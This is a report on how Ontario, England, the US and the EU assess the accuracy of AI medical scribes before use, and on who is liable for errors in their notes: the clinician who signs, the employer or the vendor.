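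Live demonstrations are also practical. Canada Health Infoway, a federally funded organisation, used them and vendor testing to choose scribes for a national programme. It planned to give up to 10,000 primary care clinicians a free one-year licence, and more than 10,000 registered within two weeks. According to the C.D. Howe Institute, about 90% of clinicians in an independent evaluation rated the scribe as valuable to their practice, which shows that clinicians welcome the tools but doesn't measure their accuracy.

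### Developments since the audit

The list has grown to 29 vendors. Supply Ontario (2026) reopened it in January, before the audit came out. Vendors already on the list could not apply, so the original 20 were not retested in that round.

In June, Giancola and Vescera reported in *How an approved medical transcription tool is linked to an AI-generated news* that the website of ADGScribe, one of the approved vendors, carried glowing reviews from two doctors who do not seem to exist. The reporters found neither name in any provincial register of physicians, and found the same headshots elsewhere online under other names. The company did not answer their questions, and Supply Ontario still lists the product. Fake reviews would be a good reason not to take a vendor's other declarations on trust, though they would not prove that the product's notes are bad.

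A spokesperson for Ontario's health minister told the same reporters that about 5,000 physicians in the province use an AI scribe and that there are no known reports of patient harm. This is only mildly reassuring, because doctors can't report errors they don't notice. France Gélinas, the opposition's health critic, wants the province to restart the procurement and make every vendor reapply.

The province has also begun a much larger purchase. In July it started procuring a province-wide medical record system for primary care, again through a list of approved vendors and with Supply Ontario's help, according to Santis Health (2026). Raza and Spithoff had urged Supply Ontario to apply the lessons from the scribes before that process began.

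The government says it has acted on some of the recommendations, but the auditor has not yet checked. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Ontario Auditor General Tables 2026 Annual Report* (2026), released on 1 December, announces seven audits, none of them about AI scribes. The auditor normally follows up after two years, which would be in 2028, around the time the list's first term ends.

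## What buyers and regulators elsewhere require before a tool is used

Ontario at least had medical professionals read notes from every AI scribe before approving it. England requires no such test for its national list of suppliers, and no US federal rule requires anyone to measure a scribe's accuracy before a hospital starts using it. Both countries leave testing to the organisations that buy the tools. European Union law will require accuracy figures for some medical AI, but this requirement does not apply yet and may never cover a scribe that only writes notes.

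| System | Must anyone measure accuracy before use? | Who measures it, and on whose data? | Do staff see the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| England (NHS) | Buyers should ask for evidence, but there is no common test or pass mark | The supplier, then each buyer on its own notes | Not required |
| United States, federal rules | No | Each hospital decides | Not required for scribes |
| United States, Joint Commission guidance | Recommended, not binding | The hospital, on local data | Staff should get guidance on each tool |
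| Veterans Health Administration | It chose to run a test | 30 raters, on five staged visits | It published average scores |
| European Union, high-risk AI | Yes, once the duties apply | The manufacturer, with an outside body's review | Accuracy must appear in the instructions for use |

### England's list of suppliers

NHS England invited suppliers of ambient voice technology to apply for its registry in October 2025 and published the first list in January 2026. That list had 19 suppliers, including Microsoft, Heidi Health and Tortus (HTN, *NHS England lists 19 suppliers meeting criteria for ambient voice registry*, 2026). By 8 October 2026, NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30. Patient Safety Learning estimated that over a hundred firms supply the NHS and that the first list covered about a fifth of them.

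Suppliers certify themselves for the registry. NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*, the notice that invites applications, asks each supplier for:

- a current assessment against the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, the NHS's standard checks on digital products
- evidence of benefit in the NHS, which can be a case study or a report
- a video showing that the product can do what the application pack requires
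- a document about performance and monitoring
- a price list and material to share with buyers

The notice doesn't mention an error rate or a common set of recordings. A case study showing that appointments got shorter could count as evidence of benefit even if it included no data on whether the notes were right. The performance document may not cover accuracy either, since the measures NHS England lists for it include availability, response times and the ability to handle more users.

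NHS England then checks only that the documents are complete. According to the registry page, the local NHS organisation is responsible for all assurance. NHS organisations can ask NHS England's procurement hub for a supplier's evidence. A GP choosing a scribe for the practice can therefore read it, but a nurse in a large hospital would probably have to request it through their employer.

The registry still helps buyers, who previously had to ask every vendor for the same documents and can now find them in one place.

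### What the local buyer has to do

Two NHS safety standards apply to AI scribes, whether or not they are medical devices. The law firm Bird & Bird warns suppliers that they cannot avoid compliance. DCB0129 requires the supplier to document its case that the product is safe. DCB0160 requires the buyer to write its own safety case, keep a log of hazards and plan how to monitor them.

These documents can make a buyer think carefully about what might go wrong, but they may not include a measured error rate. A hazard log could list "allergy missing from the note" as a risk and the clinician's review as the safeguard, without anyone having measured how often the scribe omits allergies or how often clinicians notice.

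NHS England also tells buyers to define measures of accuracy, audit notes, and confirm that the product works for people with different accents. Buyers can pilot a product for up to four months, but the supplier must meet the requirements during that time too. The advice is sound, and a large hospital with a clinical safety team could follow it, but a small general practice would struggle, though it can ask its integrated care board, the regional NHS body, for help.

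Buyers are also under pressure to move quickly. The NHS's three-year planning framework directs organisations to deploy scribes "at pace", according to NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*. A hospital that spends six months testing a product could look slow beside one that accepted the supplier's figures.

Staff get less information than buyers. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells them to check that their organisation has approved the product and to find out what rules apply. A clinician who does both still won't know how often the scribe's drafts omit a diagnosis.

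### When a scribe counts as a medical device

On 29 July 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, published guidance on which AI scribes it regulates. Many scribes do not count as medical devices, including some that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review.

NHS England's April 2025 guidance had previously treated many more scribes as devices, according to York, writing for the consultancy 8fold Governance. When NHS England invited applications for the registry that October, it required suppliers to hold Class I device registration, which is for the lowest-risk devices.

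MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) bases the decision on a product's intended purpose, which regulators determine from the manufacturer's instructions, labels and marketing. A product is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease, among other medical purposes. The guidance works through nine examples, including these:

| What the product does | Medical device? |
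|---|---|
| Transcribes a consultation | No |
| Summarises a consultation for the clinician to review | No |
| Suggests codes that match terms people said aloud | No |
| Drafts a discharge summary from the conversation and the patient's record | No |
| Summarises a consultation, but its maker claims it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning" | Yes |
| Offers "generated insights" with possible diagnoses, alongside a disclaimer | Yes |
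| Files the record and orders tests without a clinician's review | Yes |

The second and fifth products in the table work identically and differ only in their marketing. One reason to regulate them differently is that a doctor who has read that a scribe guides diagnosis may rely on it more. Taking marketing into account also stops a vendor from advertising medical benefits and then avoiding regulation with a line of small print.

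Whether an AI scribe counts as a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do, not on how often it is wrong. The MHRA says unintended outputs, such as hallucinations, do not in themselves give a product a new purpose, although it expects manufacturers to design against them. A scribe intended only to summarise conversations does not become a medical device because it invents an allergy.

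A scribe may also become a medical device after a hospital has bought it, if an update adds suggested diagnoses. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA, tells hospital boards to review changes in what a product does. It also says contracts should give buyers the right to audit suppliers and manage changes, including updates to the AI model.

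The notice inviting applications to the registry still required Class I registration in the version published on 29 July, the day the MHRA said that many scribes aren't devices. The revised guidance for buyers calls for registration only "as applicable". A vendor whose scribe only summarises may be unsure whether it can still join the registry.

### Whether the change makes scribes less safe

Supporters of the change want rules in proportion to the risk. The joint letter says the guidance reflects a recommendation by the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. The technology trade body techUK welcomed the guidance's clarity in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026). Health Business' *MHRA publishes guidance on ambient voice technology* reports that the guidance should help developers and the NHS adopt the tools "safely and with confidence". The MHRA reasons that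 software can write a document that is useful to doctors without having a medical purpose. For example, software that summarises a meeting of specialists does not diagnose anyone.

The old requirement was also working poorly. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a review of products available online in November 2025, found 118 AI scribes aimed at health care. Only nine claimed Class I status, and the researchers could find only six of those on the MHRA's register. Of the 118, 88 had a data-protection statement, but their makers rarely provided documents to support it.

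These numbers make the market look worse than what NHS staff were using. Only 46 of the 118 products were clearly available in Britain or the NHS, and 15 were not accessible to British users. The researchers also finished collecting data before the registry opened. Even so, a clinician who tried to check a product's status that autumn would often have found no information.

The Royal College of Physicians objects that summarising takes judgement. *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* calls AI scribes "inference machines" because they determine which facts are important enough to include. Anne Kinderlerer, the college's digital health lead, warns that failures could destroy confidence and lead to harsher rules later. The college also expects more of the responsibility for errors to fall on clinicians and hospitals.

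The objection about judgement is a good one. If an AI scribe leaves out a diagnosis, the next doctor has less information to base a decision on, even though the scribe never suggested a treatment. The MHRA answers that a clinician reviews the summary first, but reviewers miss many omissions.

BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports similar dismay among doctors and patient advocates, who say the decision relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. They also worry that some scribes compress audio by discarding sound the software classifies as unnecessary. If this removes a patient's quiet answer, the answer will be missing from the transcript too, so checking the note against the transcript will not reveal the omission.

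The college's other worry, that the decision will leave hospitals with tools that can't work together, is less convincing. The joint letter tells NHS organisations that any scribe they buy should connect to the patient record, whatever its regulatory status.

However, device registration would not have given staff an accuracy figure they could trust. Manufacturers declare for themselves that a Class I product meets the rules, as Tortus had done for its scribe, so the change removed only the vendor's own declaration. Only products in Class IIa or above need certification from an outside body. These include software that gives a diagnosis or decisive information for one.

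It also removed some duties that apply after a product goes on sale. Manufacturers of medical devices have to monitor their products in use and report serious incidents to the MHRA. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* summarises a workshop it ran in February 2026. Participants, whose views are not MHRA policy, discussed how products outside device law are not subject to this monitoring, and spoke favourably of extra oversight for them. They also pointed out that a low error rate can affect many patients once a product is widely used. If one note in 1,000 contained a dangerous error that nobody caught, a million consultations would produce 1,000 such notes.

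The MHRA could address much of this concern without treating every scribe as a device. A rule requiring vendors to monitor errors and report serious ones would cover the products that now fall outside device law, and NHS England could make it a condition of joining the registry. A common accuracy test would help even more, because neither the old rules nor the new ones require one.

### American device law and the end of AI labels

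In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed administrative support software, and much record-keeping software, from the definition of a medical device. Vendors generally treat AI scribes that only draft notes as outside device law, so they don't have to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) how often the drafts are wrong. As in Britain, a product that also recommends a diagnosis may need the regulator's review.

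Another set of federal rules came closer to giving users information about accuracy. Since January 2025, developers of certified health records have had to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, such as an alert for sepsis. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists among these who built and paid for the tool, what data it learned from, how its developer validated it and how well it performs. People often call this disclosure a model card, and the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared it to a nutrition label.

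It is doubtful how far the requirement ever covered scribes. C&M Health Law's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024) quotes the definition, which covers technology that supports decisions by producing a "prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis". A tool that suggests billing codes might qualify, since coding is a kind of classification, but a summary of a conversation fits the definition less well. The rule was also about tools supplied by the developer of a hospital's health record, so it would have given little help to a hospital that bought its scribe from a separate company.

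The requirement will end within weeks. In October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which sets the certification rules, finalised *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5. According to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026), the rule removes 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revises another seven. ONC had proposed removing 34 and kept many of those, but it still dropped the model cards. Developers will also no longer have to show that they manage the risks of their predictive tools.

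GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review of the rule's procedure, gives 28 December 2026 as the main effective date, and the old requirements apply until then.

The agency argues that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care and that the work of producing them discouraged investment. It also says algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports estimated savings of $108.1 million a year. That figure covers the whole rule, so it doesn't show how much the cards cost.

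Most people who commented on the proposal opposed removing the cards. Some replied that the cards were most useful to the hospital teams that choose and monitor AI, and that clinicians were never the main readers. This is a better argument than the agency's, because a buyer has time to study how a tool was validated and a doctor in the middle of an appointment doesn't. Federal policy also now relies on buyers to do the checking. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to demand the same 31 facts in their contracts. A large hospital group may get them, but a small clinic may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

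### Voluntary guidance and local testing

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, published AI guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies. In *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, Yoo, Ratican and colleagues describe the guidance as non-binding.

The advice is fairly demanding. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), an opinion article in JAMA, summarises it: hospitals should request model cards and data on bias from vendors, test tools on local data, and audit them regularly for bias. They should also train staff for their particular roles and give them guidance on each tool. A hospital that followed all of it could tell its clinicians a good deal about the AI scribe they use.

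CHAI's guidance allows organisations to interpret local validation "flexibly" to suit their circumstances, so one hospital might compare 500 notes with recordings while another asks ten doctors whether they like the drafts. CHAI also tells hospitals to request model cards, but the federal government is ending the requirement to produce some of them.

In June 2026, the Joint Commission added a voluntary certification for responsible AI use. It covers governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring and validation, and transparency and training, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026). Assessors may check, for example, whether a hospital has written rules on permitted uses of AI. Aaron Miri, chief digital officer of Baptist Health, said his organisation and others had long awaited the certification.

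The certificate applies to the hospital, and 24x7's *Joint Commission releases voluntary responsible use AI healthcare certification* notes that it does not validate individual products. The certificate could still help staff indirectly, because a hospital that has to explain how it monitors AI is more likely to do some monitoring. But a nurse at a certified hospital can't conclude from the certificate that anyone has measured errors in the handoff summaries.

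It is hard to say how many hospitals test the tools that draft their notes. In the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey, 61% of hospitals that used predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias. Those figures are dated and concern tools such as sepsis alerts. They probably overstate how many hospitals would test a note-drafting tool, because predictions are easier to test. A hospital can eventually check a sepsis prediction against the patient's record, but to find an omission in a note, someone usually has to keep a recording and listen to it.

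### Two public bodies that checked

The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for American veterans, has shown that a large health system can compare products before relying on them. It compared 11 AI scribes with human note-takers, and the human notes scored higher.

This test was better than Ontario's in several ways. It used five recordings instead of two, the raters didn't know who had written each note, and they could compare the scribes' notes with notes written by people. Telling buyers that a scribe writes worse notes than their own staff is more useful than giving them a score of 12 out of 20. One noisy recording also revealed a weakness that wouldn't have shown up in a quiet demonstration.

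The Veterans study is a good model for comparing products, but five visits are too few to estimate how often a scribe makes a rare, dangerous mistake. A hospital that wanted an error rate for its own clinics would need many more consultations.

Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, has checked AI tools already in use in one of its pilots. The pilot, WISeR, uses AI in six states to help decide prior authorization requests. According to Nonalgorithmic, Medicare's administrators sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors in the first three months. The problems included late decisions and denials that seemed wrong.

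In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians had reviewed them. The reviewers therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not:

(84 − 62) ÷ (100 − 62) = 0.58

The AI may have been right about some of those requests. A cautious system might sensibly approve only the clear cases and leave the rest to people. But the vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denials, so they have less reason to design software that approves more requests.

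Medicare could calculate these figures because it recorded both the AI's result and the final decision, but it didn't publish them. The public learned about them in October 2026 because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had sued for the records.

### European Union rules

Whether a product counts as a medical device in the EU depends first on whether the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, much as in Britain. A scribe that only documents a conversation may therefore fall outside the EU's Medical Device Regulation. If a scribe does count as a device, the EU's rules are stricter than Britain's. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in Class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess it. Much of the equivalent software could be in Class I under the older rules that Britain still uses.

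The EU's device rules apply in Northern Ireland, so a vendor that sells the same AI scribe in Belfast and Liverpool may have to assess it under both EU and British rules.

The EU's AI Act builds on this classification. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires an outside assessment of the device. The manufacturer of a high-risk system must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The buyer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

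Under these duties, buyers would receive several of the answers that English and American buyers have to ask for. A hospital would get an accuracy figure without negotiating for it, and could pass it on to staff. But the figure would still come from the manufacturer, and might be based on consultations very different from the hospital's own.

As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act applies its requirements for high-risk AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028. Under either date, hospitals can't rely on these requirements yet. A vendor can also avoid them by limiting its AI scribe to transcripts and summaries, if regulators agree that such a product has no medical purpose. A scribe that suggests diagnoses would still have to meet the accuracy requirement.

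## Who is liable for an error: signer, employer or vendor

A patient injured by an error in a clinical note can usually claim against the clinician who signed it or the clinician's employer. Claiming against the vendor is much harder in Britain, because product liability law there covers physical goods but probably not standalone software. New EU rules will let patients claim against software vendors without proving carelessness, for products marketed from 9 December 2026. No publicly known malpractice case has concerned an AI scribe's note, so lawyers are still working mostly from general principles.

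### A wrong drug in a signed note

Suppose a hospital doctor in England tells a patient with high blood pressure and asthma to take amlodipine. The hospital's AI scribe writes "atenolol", another blood pressure drug, and the doctor signs the note without noticing the error. A colleague later prescribes atenolol from the note. Atenolol can tighten the airways of people with asthma, and the patient has a severe attack.

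This case is invented, but most of the scribes that Ontario first approved had made this kind of mistake in the province's test. English law offers several possible claims:

| Claim | Who claims against whom | What the claimant must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | patient against doctor | the doctor's care fell below an acceptable standard and caused the injury |
| Vicarious liability | patient against hospital | an employee's negligence at work caused the injury |
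| The hospital's own duty | patient against hospital | the treatment was careless, or the hospital was careless in choosing the tool or training staff |
| Product liability | patient against vendor | the software counts as a product, was defective and caused the injury |
| Contract | hospital against vendor | the vendor broke a term or had promised to cover the loss |

### The doctor who signed

English courts judge doctors by the Bolam test, which asks whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did. That opinion must also withstand logical analysis. In 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges, published a non-binding statement on how existing law applies to harm from AI. The law firm Clyde & Co's analysis of the statement, *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), concludes that the Bolam test will remain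 central to clinical negligence.

A doctor who signed the note unread would have a weak defence, because NHS England tells users to review every output and courts take official guidance into account. A doctor who read the note but missed the wrong drug could point out that physicians in experiments also missed many errors. This probably wouldn't help much, because the test is whether responsible doctors would defend the conduct as proper practice, and few would defend overlooking the name of a drug they had just prescribed.

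The taskforce also considers how well the professional understood the tool. According to Clyde & Co, a doctor who doesn't understand an AI tool well enough may be unable to show reasonable care in using it. This could be hard on hospital staff, who rarely know their AI scribe's error rate. A court might decide that the hospital should have told the doctor, but the doctor would still have to make that argument.

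The patient must then prove causation, meaning that proper care would probably have prevented the injury. This is fairly simple when the error is a wrong drug. If the doctor had corrected the note, the colleague would have prescribed amlodipine. The colleague may share the blame for giving atenolol to someone with asthma. Causation is harder to prove when the note omits a fact, because the patient must show that the next clinician would have acted differently had they known it. Where several causes combine, the taskforce sees no reason in principle why courts could not apply the easier test of whether the AI error materially contributed to the harm.

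Before any of this, the patient has to show that the doctor said "amlodipine". A recording would settle this, but a hospital may delete it within weeks, while a patient in England normally has three years to start a claim. Once the recording is gone, the main written evidence is the note itself. A doctor who asked about asthma, but whose scribe left the answer out, may also struggle to prove that the conversation took place.

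### The hospital that employed the doctor and chose the scribe

An employer is vicariously liable for negligence by its staff in the course of their work. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* explains that nobody can be vicariously liable for the AI, because it is not a legal person. To hold the employer vicariously liable, the patient must therefore show that an employee used the AI wrongfully. In the invented case, that employee is the doctor who signed the note or the colleague who prescribed from it.

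Hospitals also owe patients a duty that they can't hand over to anyone else. If a hospital pays a company to do part of the work, it is still responsible to the patient for that work being done carefully. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) describes the taskforce's example of an NHS trust that buys an AI diagnostic tool and uses it in patient care. If the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect. The same reasoning should apply to an AI scribe, because keeping an accurate record is part of treating a patient, but no court has confirmed this.

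This duty could matter most when the clinician was careful. Clyde & Co describes a situation in which a clinician reasonably relies on an AI tool, its output is wrong and the patient is harmed. The claim against the clinician would then fail because the clinician was not negligent, but the patient might still succeed against the hospital by relying on the hospital's own duty.

A patient could also argue that the hospital was careless in buying the scribe or in introducing it without training. The evidence would include the hospital's procurement files, hazard log and audits. Clyde & Co advises defendants to preserve records of training, validation, warnings and human oversight. If the hazard log lists the doctor's review as the only safeguard, the patient's lawyer will ask how the hospital knew that the review worked.

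NHS England places responsibility on both the user and the organisation. It tells staff they are "professionally responsible" for the information AI scribes collect on their behalf. In its guidance for buyers, it warns that liability may default to the trust or primary care provider if no other liable party can be identified, or if the supplier has too little insurance. The organisation could still sue the supplier. NHS England also admits that this area of law is "largely uncharted".

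An NHS hospital doctor seldom pays the compensation personally. The patient claims against the trust, and NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against English hospitals, deals with it. The doctor may still face a complaint, an internal investigation or the professional regulator. The people who selected the AI scribe face none of these.

General practice is different because the partners who own a practice may both buy the scribe and sign its notes. When the national registry of suppliers opened in January 2026, NHS England repeated that practices "may still be liable" for negligence claims arising from AI, according to Pulse's *GPs urged to use NHSE-listed AI transcription tools in patient consultations*. A conference of local GP committees had voted in 2025 for state-backed indemnity to cover AI failures, including documentation failures.

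### Why the vendor is hard to reach in Britain

Product liability looks attractive to an injured patient because it doesn't require proof that anyone was careless. *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (1 Crown Office Row, 2026) explains that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes manufacturers liable for defective products, subject to certain defences.

The patient would first have to show that a scribe is a product. Marks & Clerk's *Doctors, bots and the buck* reports that courts have held that software is not a product under the Act. Clyde & Co thinks a chatbot may fall outside the definition, while radiology equipment with built-in AI might meet it. A scribe that runs as an app on the doctor's own phone is closer to the chatbot.

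The patient could instead sue the vendor for negligence, but would have to show that the vendor owed them a duty of care and was careless in designing, testing or describing the scribe. Much of the evidence would be in the vendor's internal test results. The vendor would also argue that it had told users to check every draft.

Medical Protection, which supports and indemnifies doctors facing claims, warns in *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) that clinicians risk becoming a "liability sink" for faults in systems they barely control. In one of its invented cases, a GP follows an AI tool's advice to increase a patient's dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and the patient has a serious bleed. Medical Protection argues that the developer should share liability for the flawed advice. It wants Parliament to change the law to treat AI systems as products, so that patients could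 claim against developers without proving carelessness.

Medical Protection has a financial interest in shifting liability to developers, because its members would then face fewer claims. Its warning that doctors could be "wholly liable" also fits private practice better than NHS hospitals, where, as it acknowledges, taxpayers ultimately pay. But its main argument is sound. A vendor, unlike a doctor, can reduce the number of wrong drugs in its tool's drafts, and it has less reason to do so if it bears none of the cost of errors.

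The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing whether product liability should cover software. In June it expected to consult the public in the second half of 2026, and any change in the law would take longer. eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* reports that the health department has promised to review Medical Protection's proposals and that NHS Resolution is drafting guidelines on AI liability.

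### What the contract can shift

A hospital that has compensated a patient may try to recover the money from the vendor. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, it can claim a share from anyone else who is liable for the same injury. If the patient had no valid claim against the vendor, the hospital can't use the Act and has to rely on its contract with the vendor.

Software contracts often contain clauses that would affect the outcome:

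| Clause | Effect after the atenolol injury |
|---|---|
| Duty to review output | the vendor can argue that the hospital broke the contract when its doctor missed the error |
| Accuracy disclaimer | the hospital can't claim that the vendor promised correct notes |
| Liability cap | the vendor pays no more than a fixed amount |
| Indemnity from the vendor | the vendor covers the hospital's loss, subject to any cap or exceptions |
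| Indemnity from the buyer | the hospital must cover the vendor's loss if the patient sues the vendor |

A cap can leave the buyer with most of the bill:

cost to the hospital = compensation − amount recovered from the vendor

Even an impressive indemnity from the vendor may be worth little if a low cap applies to it. In a hypothetical case where the patient receives £400,000 and the contract limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees of £100,000, the hospital pays at least £300,000.

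Vendors have reasons to limit the liability they accept. Many build their scribes on another company's language model, and A&O Shearman's *AI liability* points out that an application developer may have to bear any risk it cannot pass back to the model's developer. A small vendor that accepted unlimited liability for every note could go bankrupt after a few serious claims, which wouldn't help the hospital or the patient.

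Buyers can still negotiate over liability. NHS England advises them to involve their lawyers before buying and to set out in the contract each side's liability and what happens if the buyer customises the scribe. If a hospital writes its own note template and the scribe then leaves out allergies, the vendor may blame the template. Small practices have less bargaining power, but they can still read the indemnity clause. Pallavi Bradshaw, a medical director at Medical Protection, told Pulse that GPs should be cautious about agreeing to indemnify suppliers against claims.

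The employed doctor who signs the note is usually not a party to the employer's contract with the vendor. In April 2026, a group of hospitals in south-west London announced a contract with the Australian vendor Lyrebird Health that would supply its scribe to 10,000 clinicians in the first year, according to Mills & Reeve's *NHS England sets out the rules for safe use* (2026). English law generally lets only the parties to a contract enforce it, unless the contract gives rights to others, so a doctor in such a scheme normally can't use the vendor's indemnity or sue the vendor for breaking a promise about accuracy.

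If the hospital has promised the vendor that users will review every draft, each doctor who skips a review makes it harder for the hospital to enforce the contract. The hospital made that promise on the doctors' behalf and decides how much time they have to keep it. Like doctors, patients aren't parties to the contract, so its liability cap doesn't limit what they can claim from the hospital or the vendor.

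### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces rules from 1985, makes clear that software is a product. This includes AI systems, whether they run on a device or as an online service. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. An AI scribe that hospitals already use may stay under the old rules until its vendor substantially changes it.

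If the atenolol error happened in Germany with a newly marketed scribe, the patient would have to prove that the scribe was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Whether the vendor had been careful wouldn't matter. The doctor's failure to notice the error wouldn't reduce what the vendor owed the patient, because the directive doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability when someone else contributes to the damage.

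The patient would also get help with proof. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, a court may presume a product defective if an "obvious malfunction" during reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage. This might apply if a tool records a different drug from the one the doctor clearly named. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a patient who shows that a defect is likely may also benefit from a presumption.

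Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and present it in an understandable form. A patient who sues could therefore learn an AI scribe's error rate that the doctor who signed the note had never seen.

A vendor would probably argue that nobody is entitled to expect perfect drafts and that its instructions required users to review them. The patient could reply that it is foreseeable that busy doctors will miss errors. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that courts will have to decide which software errors justify compensation. Some countries let manufacturers escape liability for defects that nobody could have discovered when the product went on sale. That defence looks weak for AI scribes, because researchers have for years documented drafts that contain wrong drugs and invented findings.

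Under the directive, a vendor can be liable for a defect that an update introduces after the sale, if the vendor still controls the software. This helps patients because vendors can change a scribe's model without the hospital noticing. If the vendor is outside the EU, a patient may be able to claim against an importer or another company in the supply chain.

Medical Protection notes that a vendor cannot use a contract to exclude or cap its liability under the directive. This protects the injured patient, but a hospital that wants to recover its own losses would still depend largely on the terms it negotiated with the vendor.

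Patients' rights on 9 December will depend on where they live, because each member state has to write the directive into its own law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve countries had draft laws and seven had taken first steps, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany has since passed its law and published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Austria finished consulting on a draft on 12 November but had no government bill before parliament by 4 December.

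If a country misses the deadline, a patient suing a private vendor there may have to rely on the old national law until parliament acts. The UK doesn't have to adopt the directive, but Medical Protection expects it to apply automatically in Northern Ireland. If it does, a patient in Belfast could have a claim against a vendor where a patient in Liverpool would have none.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that members of the European Parliament are split over whether to add to these rules by bringing back separate legislation on AI liability. One Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

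### Lawsuits and enforcement so far

*Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) reported no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes as of September 2026. Bill Satterwhite, a doctor and lawyer whom Brady interviewed, cautioned that this "doesn't mean there are zero". Some disputes may have ended in private settlements. Medical Protection says that negligence claims can take years to arise, so claims from the recent growth in AI use may not have appeared yet.

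The absence of cases is weak evidence that wrong notes rarely hurt anyone. A patient who receives the wrong drug may never learn that an AI scribe wrote the note, and the doctor's signature makes the error look like the doctor's own.

A recent lawsuit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio involves an AI scribe but concerns privacy. According to *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026), the parent who sued alleges that the hospital used Abridge's scribe without telling the family, and that Abridge used recordings sent to its servers to improve its products. The parent is asking a federal court to stop the hospital from using the scribe and to award damages. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations.

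The parent's claim could succeed even if every note was perfect, because it concerns recording families without proper consent. If the hospital wins, the result will do little to settle who pays when a scribe records the wrong drug.

Regulators can act against a vendor's marketing without waiting for an injury. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarised patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. Paxton's office alleged that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and might have misled hospitals.

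Pieces denied breaking the law and paid no fine. It agreed to explain how it defined and calculated any accuracy measures it advertised, and to tell customers about known harmful uses of its products. Hospitals elsewhere could use these terms to decide what to ask a vendor. At UC Davis, physicians found potentially serious errors in 5.3% of the drafts they rated from a different product, about 5,300 times the rate Pieces advertised. Differences in what each count included could explain most of that gap.

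The settlement did not compensate patients, and the state didn't have to prove that any patient was harmed. The state relied on consumer protection law, which punishes misleading claims. The attorney general would have had a much weaker case against a vendor that promised nothing about accuracy, even if that vendor's drafts were worse.

### What defence bodies and insurers advise

British medical defence bodies gave doctors much the same advice in 2026. Rohan Simon, chief executive of the Medical Defense Society, told Pulse that NHS England's registry "does not change the standard of care" and that a person must review every AI summary. James Doake of MDDUS, another defence body, thought the registry could help practices show that they had chosen a scribe responsibly, but warned that GPs could not necessarily defend a claim by blaming faulty AI alone.

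In July, Sarah Townley gave similar advice in Medical Protection's *AI scribe tools could be a gamechanger* (2026). Doctors are responsible for making sure the notes accurately reflect the consultation and omit nothing potentially relevant. She also advised them to get training, seek informed consent and record it. Bradshaw singled out missing "red flags", the symptoms that suggest serious illness.

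The advice is sensible for an individual doctor, who can't change the law or the hospital's contract. A doctor who follows all of it may still miss an omission, but could more easily show a court that they took reasonable care.

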